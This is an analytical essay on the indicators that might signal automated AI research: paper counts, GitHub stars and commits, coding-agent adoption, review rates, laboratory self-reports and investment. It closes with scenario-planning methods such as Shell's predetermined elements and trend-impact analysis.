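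1. Software extracts words and phrases from the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million papers from 2015 to 2021, and builds a dictionary of concepts.
2. It searches Scopus for each concept and collects the matching papers back to 1996.
3. It ranks the concepts by "activeness", the share of a concept's papers that appeared in the latest three years.
4. Analysts discard errors and groups of papers with little in common. They then improve the search terms for the remaining concepts and add patents and research projects funded by the European Union.

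The third step uses a simple ratio:

activeness = papers from 2021–2023 ÷ papers from 1996–2023

A topic with the same number of papers every year would score about 11 per cent. The topic of large language models scored 99.04 per cent, although the earliest matching documents date from 1996.

Activeness is easy to calculate, but it does not reflect the order of events within the three years. A topic that peaked in 2021 and had collapsed by 2023 can score as high as one that is still growing. A change of vocabulary can also look like a new technology because, as Eulaerts and colleagues explain, the software detects new terms that researchers sometimes adopt for things they have studied for years. Typing errors and conference names produce false positives too. Analysts have to remove all of these by hand, which Eulaerts and colleagues call tedious but unavoidable in such a sensitive search.

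The large language models entry also shows a surge in papers that came too late to serve as a warning. Eulaerts and colleagues attribute the entry's high score to recent developments and the launch of commercial products in the previous two years. Millions of people were already using those products when the centre listed the technology as a weak signal. A writer looking for early signs of automated research could face the same delay.

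### BackTrend: looking for precursors in old papers

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, tested whether AI systems could identify the precursors of a research topic from papers published before it matured. They used the 25 AI topics that the Joint Research Centre's report treats as early signals, but counted them as having matured by 2024. This difference shows how loosely researchers use the term "weak signal".

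To find the precursors, Zhou and colleagues worked backwards. They collected about 278,000 papers on the 25 topics from 2019 to 2024. A language model then extracted research problems and methods from the abstracts of those published up to 2023, and software grouped similar ones. One candidate under "large language models", for example, was retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer. For each candidate, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of the topic's papers that dealt with it each year. A candidate had to pass four tests:

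- It was rare before the year in which it began to grow.
- Its share then rose along a roughly exponential curve.
- The growth did not collapse before the end of 2023.
- Its share in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its highest share in any earlier year.

The four tests left 125 candidates. Two of the researchers checked each one and ended up with 66 validated precursors, spread over 18 of the 25 topics.

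A change in counting method weakens the last of the four tests. For the years up to 2023, Zhou and colleagues counted papers whose abstracts matched the candidate. For 2024, they counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because a research direction often changes its name as it matures. That reason is sensible, but a paper can cite earlier work in passing, so some of the required rise may come from the change of method.

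Seven AI systems then received the name of each topic and had to list at least ten precursors of one kind, problems or methods, using only evidence from before the end of 2023. Zhou and colleagues scored the lists in two main ways. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a system's predictions that match a validated precursor, with recall, the share of validated precursors that the system found:

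F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The other measure, coverage, is the share of validated precursors that match at least one of a system's ten most confident predictions. The best system, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had an F1 score of 10.1 per cent and coverage of 18.5 per cent.

The F1 score understates how well the systems did. The lists of validated precursors averaged only about two entries. A system that named ten precursors, including both on the list, would have perfect recall but a precision of 20 per cent, for an F1 score of 33 per cent. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may also have been reasonable. Two people examined 100 of them without seeing the validated list, and one judged 57 to be defensible and the other 49.

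Coverage avoids both problems because extra predictions don't lower it, but it is still poor. The best system missed more than four in five of the validated precursors, even though it was given the topic they led to. Its training data also extended past 2023 and could have included papers describing how the topics matured, which would have given it an unfair advantage. More searching did not reliably help. One research agent's coverage rose from 6.6 per cent with no searches to 18.2 per cent with eight rounds, but was only 10.4 per cent when it could search without limit.

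### False alarms and hindsight

BackTrend can't show how often a promising sign comes to nothing, because it includes only topics that matured, and its 66 precursors all kept growing. If 66 other research directions had shown the same early pattern of faint, exponential growth and then faded, the pattern would have been followed by sustained growth half the time. If 6,600 had faded, that figure would have been about 1 per cent. The benchmark would contain the same precursors in both cases, and the systems would get the same scores.

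BackTrend has cases for the numerator of a likelihood ratio but none for the denominator. Zhou and colleagues could partly fill this gap by counting the candidates in their data that grew as required until 2023 and then failed the test for 2024. That count would still leave out every topic that never matured.

The same selection makes precursors look obvious in hindsight. A reader who knows that large language models became important knows which of thousands of small research directions to examine, and never sees the ones that looked equally promising but faded. Forecasters in 2019 lacked the name of the future topic, which guided the systems in BackTrend.

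People could easily write this kind of history for automated AI research. If agents do most AI research in 2030, historians will have no trouble finding precursors among the papers of 2026, such as work on agents that write code or run experiments. If that doesn't happen, the same papers will still exist, but nobody will have a reason to call them precursors.

### A test that includes the failures

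Klavans and colleagues ran an earlier and much larger test that did include topics that failed to grow. They divided the papers in Scopus into about 100,000 research communities, clusters of papers linked by citations that each roughly correspond to a single research problem. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers increased by more than 8 per cent a year over the next three years, measured from its earlier peak if it had one. Using shares removes the effect of growth in science as a whole.

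They predicted this growth from four indicators, each adjusted to a common scale:

score = 0.292 × *stage* + 0.473 × *recency* + 0.100 × *references* + 0.113 × *journals*

*Stage* is highest when a community's share of papers peaks, and *recency* measures how new its papers are. *References* rises when its authors start citing newer work than before, and *journals* reflects the number of its papers in 250 leading journals.

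An American intelligence research programme had set a standard for useful forecasts: at least 33 per cent of the topics named should turn out to be prominent, and the forecasts should catch at least 50 per cent of all prominent topics. The method met that standard in six of nine fields. In computing, it had a precision of 42.9 per cent and a recall of 64.5 per cent for forecasts made from data up to 2014. Those rates imply the following numbers of communities:

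| | Grew exceptionally | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast to grow | 111 | 147 | 258 |
| Not forecast to grow | 61 | 2,942 | 3,003 |
| Total | 172 | 3,089 | 3,261 |

Only 5.3 per cent of the communities grew exceptionally, so a forecast of growth made exceptional growth about eight times as likely. The forecast's likelihood ratio is about 13.6, far higher than the 2.35 for Khanbayov and Kurban's warning flag, where 27 per cent of flagged topics surged. But the two studies defined topics and growth differently, so the comparison is loose.

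The result also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Klavans and colleagues derived the weights in their formula from forecasts for 2013 and 2014 in the same dataset, so the figures for 2014 don't test the formula on new data. This probably matters little, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 observations. They gained a bigger advantage by setting the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of communities that grew, which a real forecaster could not have known. The results for computing were better in a second, newer dataset, but it had used later citations to sort the papers into communities, so those forecasts relied on information from the future.

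The figures also leave out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the year of the forecast. When Klavans and colleagues included them, neither dataset met the overall standard of accuracy in any year. This seriously limits the forecasts' use for finding weak signals, because new topics usually start small. Research on language-model agents was still that small in 2024 at the conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied.

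For larger communities, the method works mainly because growth tends to continue. In the 2013 data, about 18 per cent of communities at their peak went on to grow exceptionally, compared with almost none of those that had peaked more than three years earlier. Eight of the ten highest-scoring communities in computing in 2014 grew as predicted, including the one on the internet of things (everyday devices connected to a network). It is therefore reasonable to expect a topic that is already rising to attract still more papers for three years. The study did not address whether the technology works.

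Forecast accuracy varied by field. It was lowest in the field that includes politics, law and economics, where the forecasts identified fewer than a third of the communities that grew. Klavans and colleagues suggest that low accuracy scores could identify areas where scenarios would be more useful than forecasts.

### Inflated counts and hidden work

Language models have made papers faster to write. Zhou and colleagues observe that research agents built on these models increasingly search the literature, summarise new areas and propose methods. If a group that used to write two papers a year now writes three with the same ideas and experiments, its paper count rises by half without any extra research. Khanbayov and Kurban's conference totals, for example, cannot show how much of the recent growth came from more researchers and how much from faster writing.

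If language models helped researchers write more papers without doing more research, the Joint Research Centre's activeness score would rise. Suppose a topic had steady output from 1996 to 2023, except that language models doubled the number of papers in the last three years. Its score would rise from 11 to 19 per cent, even though researchers had done no more work. Klavans and colleagues use shares, which would cancel the effect if it were equal in every topic, but it may not be. People who build research agents are probably more likely than others to write papers with them, which would inflate the figures for the topic that matters most to the running scenario.

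A paper that an agent has largely produced could be better evidence for the scenario than a paper about agents. To use it, an analyst would need to know what the agent did, how much a person corrected and whether the result was sound, and a publication count doesn't include this information.

Companies can also make the counts too low by keeping work secret. Eulaerts and colleagues found few patents in most of their AI topics, and attribute this to trade secrets, the speed of the field and the difficulty of patenting algorithms. Papers are more common, but many come from a small number of companies. Microsoft, Google and IBM were among the five organisations with the most documents in the Joint Research Centre's AI topics. Of the ten AI communities that Klavans and colleagues considered most likely to grow after 2018, Google's parent company Alphabet was the most active institution in three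 and Microsoft in one.

These figures show how much a count of papers depends on whether a few companies continue to publish, though they do not show that companies have begun to publish less. If those companies kept their work on research agents private, the number of papers could fall while the effort increased. This would be harder to correct for than inflation, because outsiders can examine extra papers but not unpublished work. The two distortions could also mask each other. University researchers might publish more with the help of language models while companies withheld their most advanced work, leaving a smooth upward trend that omitted the research most relevant to the scenario.

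### Flyorov and the missing papers

If companies hide their work, the absence of papers might be a signal. A well-known example comes from the Second World War. Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular profile, he noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

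He was right about the secrecy. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of research withheld from publication during the war.

Physicists had published eagerly about fission after its discovery in late 1938, so the abrupt stop that Flyorov noticed needed an explanation. A secret bomb project would almost certainly cause such a silence, but physicists might also have moved to other war work, such as radar, or the journals that reached him might have been incomplete. To use invented numbers, if the silence was 90 per cent likely with a bomb project and 10 per cent likely without one, the likelihood ratio would be 9, enough to raise a starting probability of 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If ordinary wartime disruption made the silence 45 per cent likely even without a bomb project, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 18 per cent. Flyorov could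 have tested these other explanations by checking whether the journals still carried papers on other branches of physics, and whether the physicists who had written about fission were still publishing on anything.

A second silence, the lack of any American response to the Soviet discovery, was weaker evidence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, reports the claim that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The blog also offers an innocent explanation, that Stalin's August 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason not to reply.

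The Soviet government also had intelligence reports, so it did not have to depend on either silence. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence had reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. The Kremlin may therefore have learned little from Flyorov's letter. The letter still had some value as a second line of evidence, since a false report from a spy would not make papers disappear from a journal. According to Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

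The story has the same selection problem as BackTrend. People remember Flyorov's inference because the bomb project existed. Anyone who wrongly inferred a secret project from missing papers probably didn't become famous for it, so the case can't show how reliable such inferences are.

A lack of new papers on a topic is evidence of hidden work when papers would probably have appeared otherwise. This requires that the topic used to produce many papers, that an observer would have seen new ones, and that researchers had no ordinary reason to stop publishing, such as openly moving to another subject.

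A gap in an AI company's publications is most informative when it is limited to one subject. Suppose a company had regularly published on agents that run experiments, then stopped, while the same researchers stayed and their colleagues kept publishing on other subjects. That would be some evidence that the company considered the work on agents valuable. If the company had stopped publishing on everything, a general policy of secrecy would explain the missing papers equally well, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

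Even a selective silence would indicate effort, not success. Flyorov could suspect from the gap in the journals that a project existed, but he could not tell how far it had progressed, and the first bomb test was still three years away. A laboratory that stopped publishing on automated research might be close to achieving it, or might only have decided it was worth trying.

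## What repository activity and deployment figures can show

Work on agents leaves public traces besides papers. Programmers store and share code, mostly on the website GitHub, and companies buy agents or report what agents did for them. GitHub alone has more than 180 million developers and 395 million public repositories, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). These traces are closer to practice than a count of papers, but they mostly come from public code and ordinary business use, not from the few laboratories where the running scenario would take place.

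### What each repository measure costs to produce

If anyone can add to a count with almost no money or effort, the count may be high whether or not a writer's claim is true, so it helps to ask what adding one more unit requires.

| Measure | What it counts | Cost of one more | What a rise among agent projects could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | Users who clicked a button to bookmark or praise a repository | A click | Interest in agents |
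| Forks | Copies of a repository under another account | A click | Interest, and sometimes a plan to change the code |
| Commits | Recorded bundles of changes to the code | A programmer's time, or an instruction to an agent | Work in progress |
| Pull requests | Requests to merge changes into a project | The same, plus a reviewer's time if anyone reviews them | Changes that someone considered ready; if merged, changes that a project accepted |
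| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | Usually testing, packaging and a decision that the version is ready | Finished tools |
| Downloads | Times that a person or machine fetched a copy | Very little, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly | Use, once the analyst has removed automated traffic |

AI agents have reduced the work needed for some repository activity. In 2022 a thousand commits took a good deal of human labour, but a developer can now get a dozen from an agent with a short instruction. Commit counts from 2022 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, just as prices from different years are not unless adjusted for inflation.

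Even the measures that take more effort to produce don't show whether people are using a popular toolkit to automate research, since they may be automating other work, such as invoicing. An analyst would have to check the repositories for agents that design experiments or interpret results.

### Suspected fake stars

Stars are so cheap that people sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Start-ups buy them partly because investors look at star counts, and criminals buy them to make malicious software look trustworthy. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

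- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same repositories, with at least half the group starring each repository within 30 days.

The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Ordinary users can match either pattern by chance, and sellers' accounts also star famous projects as camouflage. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected stars and these were more than half of its new stars. Suspected stars also had to be more than a tenth of its overall total. That left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

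Nobody can tell whether a single star is fake by looking at it, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. It detected 81 per cent of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already exposed. By January 2025, about 90 per cent of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Deletion suggests that something was wrong with a repository, but it does not prove that its owner bought stars.

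Suspected fakes were under 2 per cent of all stars in the period, but they were concentrated. In July 2024, one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Of the 78 suspect repositories that reached GitHub's page of trending projects, 25 concerned AI or language models. Star counts are therefore among the least reliable for new agent projects. Any boost that bought stars gave to real popularity faded within two months. The researchers also found that the suspect accounts rarely opened pull requests or took part in discussions. These are harder to fake than stars, though the difference may shrink now that agents can write both.

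### AutoGPT in 2023

Genuine stars can mislead too. AutoGPT, released on 30 March 2023, was a program that repeatedly prompted OpenAI's model GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out with tools such as web search. A copy of its early description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, calls it "one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously". On 2 April, Changelog Nightly (2023), a newsletter about popular repositories, listed it at 2,104 stars, 1,509 of them new. It had about 49,000 by mid-April and passed 100,000 within weeks.

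AutoGPT could do very little, despite its many stars. *GAIA* (2023) tested it on questions that a human assistant could answer by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that AutoGPT answered 15 per cent of the easiest questions, 0.6 per cent of the middle group and none of the hardest, while people answered between 87 and 94 per cent at every level. GPT-4 alone scored 10 per cent on the easiest questions and 1.9 per cent on the middle group, so AutoGPT added almost nothing to the model.

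Agents became useful about two years later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, answered 64.8 per cent of GAIA's public questions across all three levels. AutoGPT's scores came from a private set, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for the difference in questions to explain. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub by Romain Robbes and colleagues, likewise reports that coding agents moved rapidly into everyday practice in the first half of 2025.

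The stars AutoGPT received on GitHub in April 2023 correctly indicated that many people wanted autonomous agents. That demand helped the company behind AutoGPT raise $12 million that October. But people would have starred an exciting demonstration whether or not it worked, so the stars had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that agents could soon do research.

The star total is also a poor measure of the project today, because it accumulates. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT*, a database entry from the spring of 2024, gives 161,310 stars, and Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* gives 187,900 on 1 November 2026, ranking it 40th on GitHub. About 86 per cent of the later total was therefore already there two and a half years earlier, and since then the project has become a platform for building agents. According to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*,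 it gained 826 stars in 61 days in the autumn of 2026, little more than half its gain on a single day in April 2023. Its developers merged 1,412 pull requests in the same 61 days, which suggests a much busier project than the slow growth in stars does.

### How much public code agents write

Coding agents often leave marks that researchers search for, such as a co-author credit on a commit or a recognisable branch name. *Agentic Much?* estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives 15 to 19 per cent for mid-October 2025. Both figures are shares of projects, some of which contain only a handful of agent-assisted commits. Demirer and colleagues found that by early 2026 one agent, Claude Code, had signed or written just over 5 per cent of all public commits.

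The choice of projects matters as much as the unit. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked only at new projects and found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample, with many projects built almost entirely by them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), published four months later, reported that most GitHub repositories show no trace of an agent. Both can be true because a large share of GitHub repositories are old projects that nobody is working on.

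*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the closest of these measurements to the running scenario. It covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Its detection methods found AI use in none of the pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 and in 17 per cent by the end of the study.

The true share is certainly higher, since developers can commit an agent's work under their own names. Demirer and colleagues used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to check how much public traces miss. In November 2025 the traces identified only 24 per cent of the people using agents that work unattended, but captured 73 per cent of the activity of the people they did identify.

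People who build AI use agents for at least a sixth of their public pull requests. This is decent evidence that agents are part of the field's daily work, but it does not show who decided what to build. A researcher may have designed the whole experiment and asked an agent only to write the code.

Human review may be a better guide to how much direction people give. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

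A fall in code review could mean that people are handing over control to AI, but it could also mean that they are overwhelmed or don't much care about the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without any explicit review, and that contributors with no ownership of the code had submitted two-thirds of them. This lack of review is hard to interpret as a sign of earned trust.

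### More code, fewer extra releases

The share of code written by AI may be much larger than the resulting increase in programmers' output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier-based study of over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The study estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised output, measured in online code contributions, by only 3.6 per cent.

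Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at successive stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task unattended. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many may have used AI privately. The table shows the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

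| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The columns add up to the main results, a rise of about 180 per cent in commits but only about 30 per cent in releases. The two figures are not quite comparable because the one for releases omits unattended agents, which cannot issue releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140 per cent, still more than four times the rise in releases.

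People often adopt a tool just as they are about to start a busy period, which could make the tool look more effective than it is. To test for this, the economists applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adoption of Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23 per cent rise in commits, far below the 109 per cent for agents. The estimates for releases are less secure because they rest on the minority of developers who had issued releases before, and because nearly all the effect came from Claude Code users. For the other two agent products, the change in releases was indistinguishable from zero.

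Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to "weak links". People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether it is ready, and writing code faster does not speed up those steps. They also checked whether the extra software was reaching app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but new apps as a group were used no more in their first three months than before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 per cent. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users have not found them, and the data do not show which.

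In research, agents could double the amount of experimental code without doubling the number of findings if people still choose the questions and judge the results. A rise in commits at a laboratory would then be weak evidence that agents do most of its research. A narrowing gap between code and finished results would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that agents were taking over the later steps. Software data show a hint of this, since agents raised the number of pull requests by considerably more than a model based on autocomplete predicted.

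### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

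By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up 109 per cent from 21.2 in early 2025. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of co-workers whose use of AI did not change in the same months, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent rise. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave rises of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice, but the estimates still vary widely.

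The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not game the public target in the easiest way, by splitting work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. The burden fell mainly on reviewers. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. The researchers caution that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

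### From access to measured effect

"Adoption" is too vague a word for a deployment figure because it can mean access, use or intensity of use. Everyone at the same company had access to AI tools, and 451 of the 564 developers in the main analysis (80 per cent) used them at some point. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the growth in spending came from developers who were giving up another tool, but even after a large correction for this, spending would have grown much faster than pull requests.

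The company's bill is revenue for its supplier, and revenue is harder to fake than a count of users. It shows that customers expect some benefit from the tool or fear falling behind without it. Still, treating the twentyfold rise as a twentyfold gain in output would have been badly wrong. For the running scenario, it would help to know whether the paying customers were research groups, and whether they were buying fewer hours of human work as a result.

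Business surveys usually measure whether firms use AI, and the result depends on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, but later asked about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 firms in 100 use AI to make what they sell and another 6 use it only for marketing or bookkeeping. The new wording would raise measured adoption from 10 to 16 per cent, and a chart that joined the two series would show a surge.

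The jump could be measured only by asking the same firms both questions for a time. Otherwise, starting a new series is safer. With the wording unchanged, adoption rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). That is steady growth in the share of firms that use AI at all, and it would look the same whether or not any laboratory was automating its research.

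*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Agents may not have increased earnings yet, or the savings may be too small or scattered for accountants to attribute to AI. The share can also stay flat while gains grow, because a company whose gain rose from 1 to 5 per cent of earnings would answer "yes" in both years. The flat share weakens the case that agents are transforming large companies, but it is poor evidence against automated research, which a few laboratories could achieve while most companies were still struggling to profit from agents.

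### Laboratories' figures about themselves

The figures most directly relevant to the scenario come from the laboratories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

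The share of code attributed to AI is the weaker evidence. By the end of the study of the software company, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, but the main estimate of the gain in output was 1.46-fold, and people were still deciding what to build. A laboratory could likewise reach 80 or even 100 per cent while researchers directed every experiment.

The 26 per cent figure measures who directs the work, so it is much closer to the question. If it rose past 50 per cent under a demanding definition of "leads", the scenario would be close to coming true at one company. But humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. The company also sells Claude, chose the definition and decided when to publish. These facts don't make the figure false, but outsiders cannot check it. They would learn more if an independent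 evaluator rated a sample of the same projects without knowing Anthropic's ratings. Until then, the change over time probably deserves more weight than the level, provided that the company kept its definition and rating method the same.

### Investment as evidence

Some writers prefer to watch what companies spend, which Sarma and colleagues call the market weight signal. Using 2025 figures, they put the combined AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. By comparison, the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, cost about $500 million over a decade.

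The companies making the largest investments are often the ones making the boldest forecasts. A company predicts that powerful AI is near, raises money by citing this prediction, and spends it on data centres. Commentators then cite the data centres as evidence for the same prediction. Anyone who has already taken the company's forecast into account learns little from the spending, because a company that believed its forecast would spend the money whether or not it was right.

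Sarma and colleagues also give the reply that these companies have "skin in the game". Unlike someone who only publishes a forecast, a company that builds data centres for demand that never arrives loses billions. Spending on that scale is good evidence that executives take the possibility seriously. They may also have seen unpublished results that justify their confidence, in which case the spending would give outsiders some information they can't get elsewhere.

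A company can invest heavily in preparing for a possibility it thinks unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that falling behind a rival with transformative AI would cost a company $2 trillion. At a probability of only 10 per cent, the expected loss is $200 billion, so an enormous investment could be prudent. Sarma and colleagues mention this competitive motive, and add that a handful of very rich companies may have few other investments as attractive.

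Spending can also help bring about what the companies predict, since AI research needs computing power. That is a reason to include it in a scenario as a cause, even where it adds little as evidence of what the companies know. It is limited as evidence for automated research in particular because the same data centres can serve chatbots and business software, so a company could have good commercial reasons to build them even if it expected people to go on running its research. Turning away paying customers so that research agents could use the machines would be more informative, because a company that expected those agents to fail would have much less reason to do it.

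## Letting signals shape a scenario without fixing it

After judging how strong a signal is, a writer has to decide what to change in the scenario. Most scenarios have branches, or alternative continuations from the same present. A signal shapes the scenario when it changes which branches the writer keeps, how much weight each one gets, or the timing or details of its events, but leaves more than one branch. If only one is left, the signal has determined the scenario.

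Determining a scenario takes far more evidence than shaping it. A signal rules out a rival branch only if it would be practically impossible in that branch, and hardly any count of papers, repositories or deployments meets this standard. Writers often treat a signal as decisive anyway, by writing only one continuation.

*Scenarios that keep several branches open are harder to plan with, but planners may have to use them.* *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, planning cannot follow the most likely forecast and must cover the full range of possibilities. The paper compares its library of AI crises with five possible worlds from the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. In a first-pass assessment, every crisis fits at least two of the five. Officials might therefore be unable to identify which world they were in even from a full-blown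 crisis.

### Predetermined elements at Shell

Pierre Wack ran the business environment division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recounts that his first attempts simply combined obvious uncertainties. In France, natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the government might or might not open up the oil market. This gave four scenarios, but managers could do nothing with them.

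Wack's remedy was to separate predetermined elements from real uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, someone who knows the Ganges and learns that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on its upper basin can predict that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that.

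Shell's planners looked for such elements in the oil market by studying what each group of actors wanted and could do. They sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil revenue productively, and concluded that no country ranked high on both. The Saudi government could not usefully have spent the revenue from the 20 million barrels a day that an oil company would have expected it to pump by 1985, and it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Meanwhile demand for imported oil was growing fast in the United States, Europe and Japan.

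In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. In one, a supply disruption coincided with the renegotiation of a price agreement in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the other, the world had enough energy. One scenario in this second family required three miracles, including large discoveries in every oil province at once. The company's exploration staff put the chance of such a discovery at 30 per cent for each province. If there were only three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 per cent.

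By 1973 the planners had ruled out, or "dammed off," the comfortable family of scenarios. Economies were booming, so a decade of low growth no longer looked plausible, and talks with governments suggested that they would react only after a crisis. The planners treated the disruption as predetermined but left open its date, the size of the price rise and the responses. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, with delays of 5 and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The disruption came in autumn 1973, about two years before the date in the earlier scenarios.

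The Shell case shows how evidence can settle one element of a scenario while the rest stays open. It can't show how often planners wrongly call something predetermined, because Wack was describing his own division's best-known success. He also admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Burt and Wright note in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that the idea of predetermined elements has received little attention since.

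Chips that a company has ordered will probably arrive, and a data centre under construction will probably open. But nobody understands AI research well enough to predict what agents will be able to do with them, as one can predict a flood at Benares from rain upstream.

### Adjusting a trend for possible events

The Millennium Project (2024), an international think tank, lists trend-impact analysis among the contributions of the American futurist Theodore Gordon. The analyst starts with a quantity instead of a set of actors, fits a curve to its past values and extends it to get a baseline in which nothing unprecedented happens. The analyst then lists events that could push the quantity off the curve and estimates each event's probability, the delay before any effect, the size of the largest effect and whether it would last. Finally, the analyst combines these estimates with the baseline,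 usually by simulating many futures, to produce an adjusted projection with a range around it.

Suppose that on the baseline, agents run 40 per cent of a laboratory's experiments without supervision in 2030. After a serious accident, regulators might require a person to approve each experiment, which would lower the figure by 16 percentage points, and the analyst gives this a 25 per cent chance. A better training method, with a 20 per cent chance, would raise the figure by 30 points. (All these numbers are invented.) The average outcome is then:

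40 − (0.25 × 16) + (0.20 × 30) = 42 per cent

If the two events are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that neither happens and the figure stays at 40. There is a 20 per cent chance of new rules alone, which give 24, a 15 per cent chance of the new method alone, which gives 70, and a 5 per cent chance of both, which give 54. The average is 42, which matches none of these outcomes and is almost identical to the baseline, so a writer who reported only the average would hide the spread from 24 to 70.

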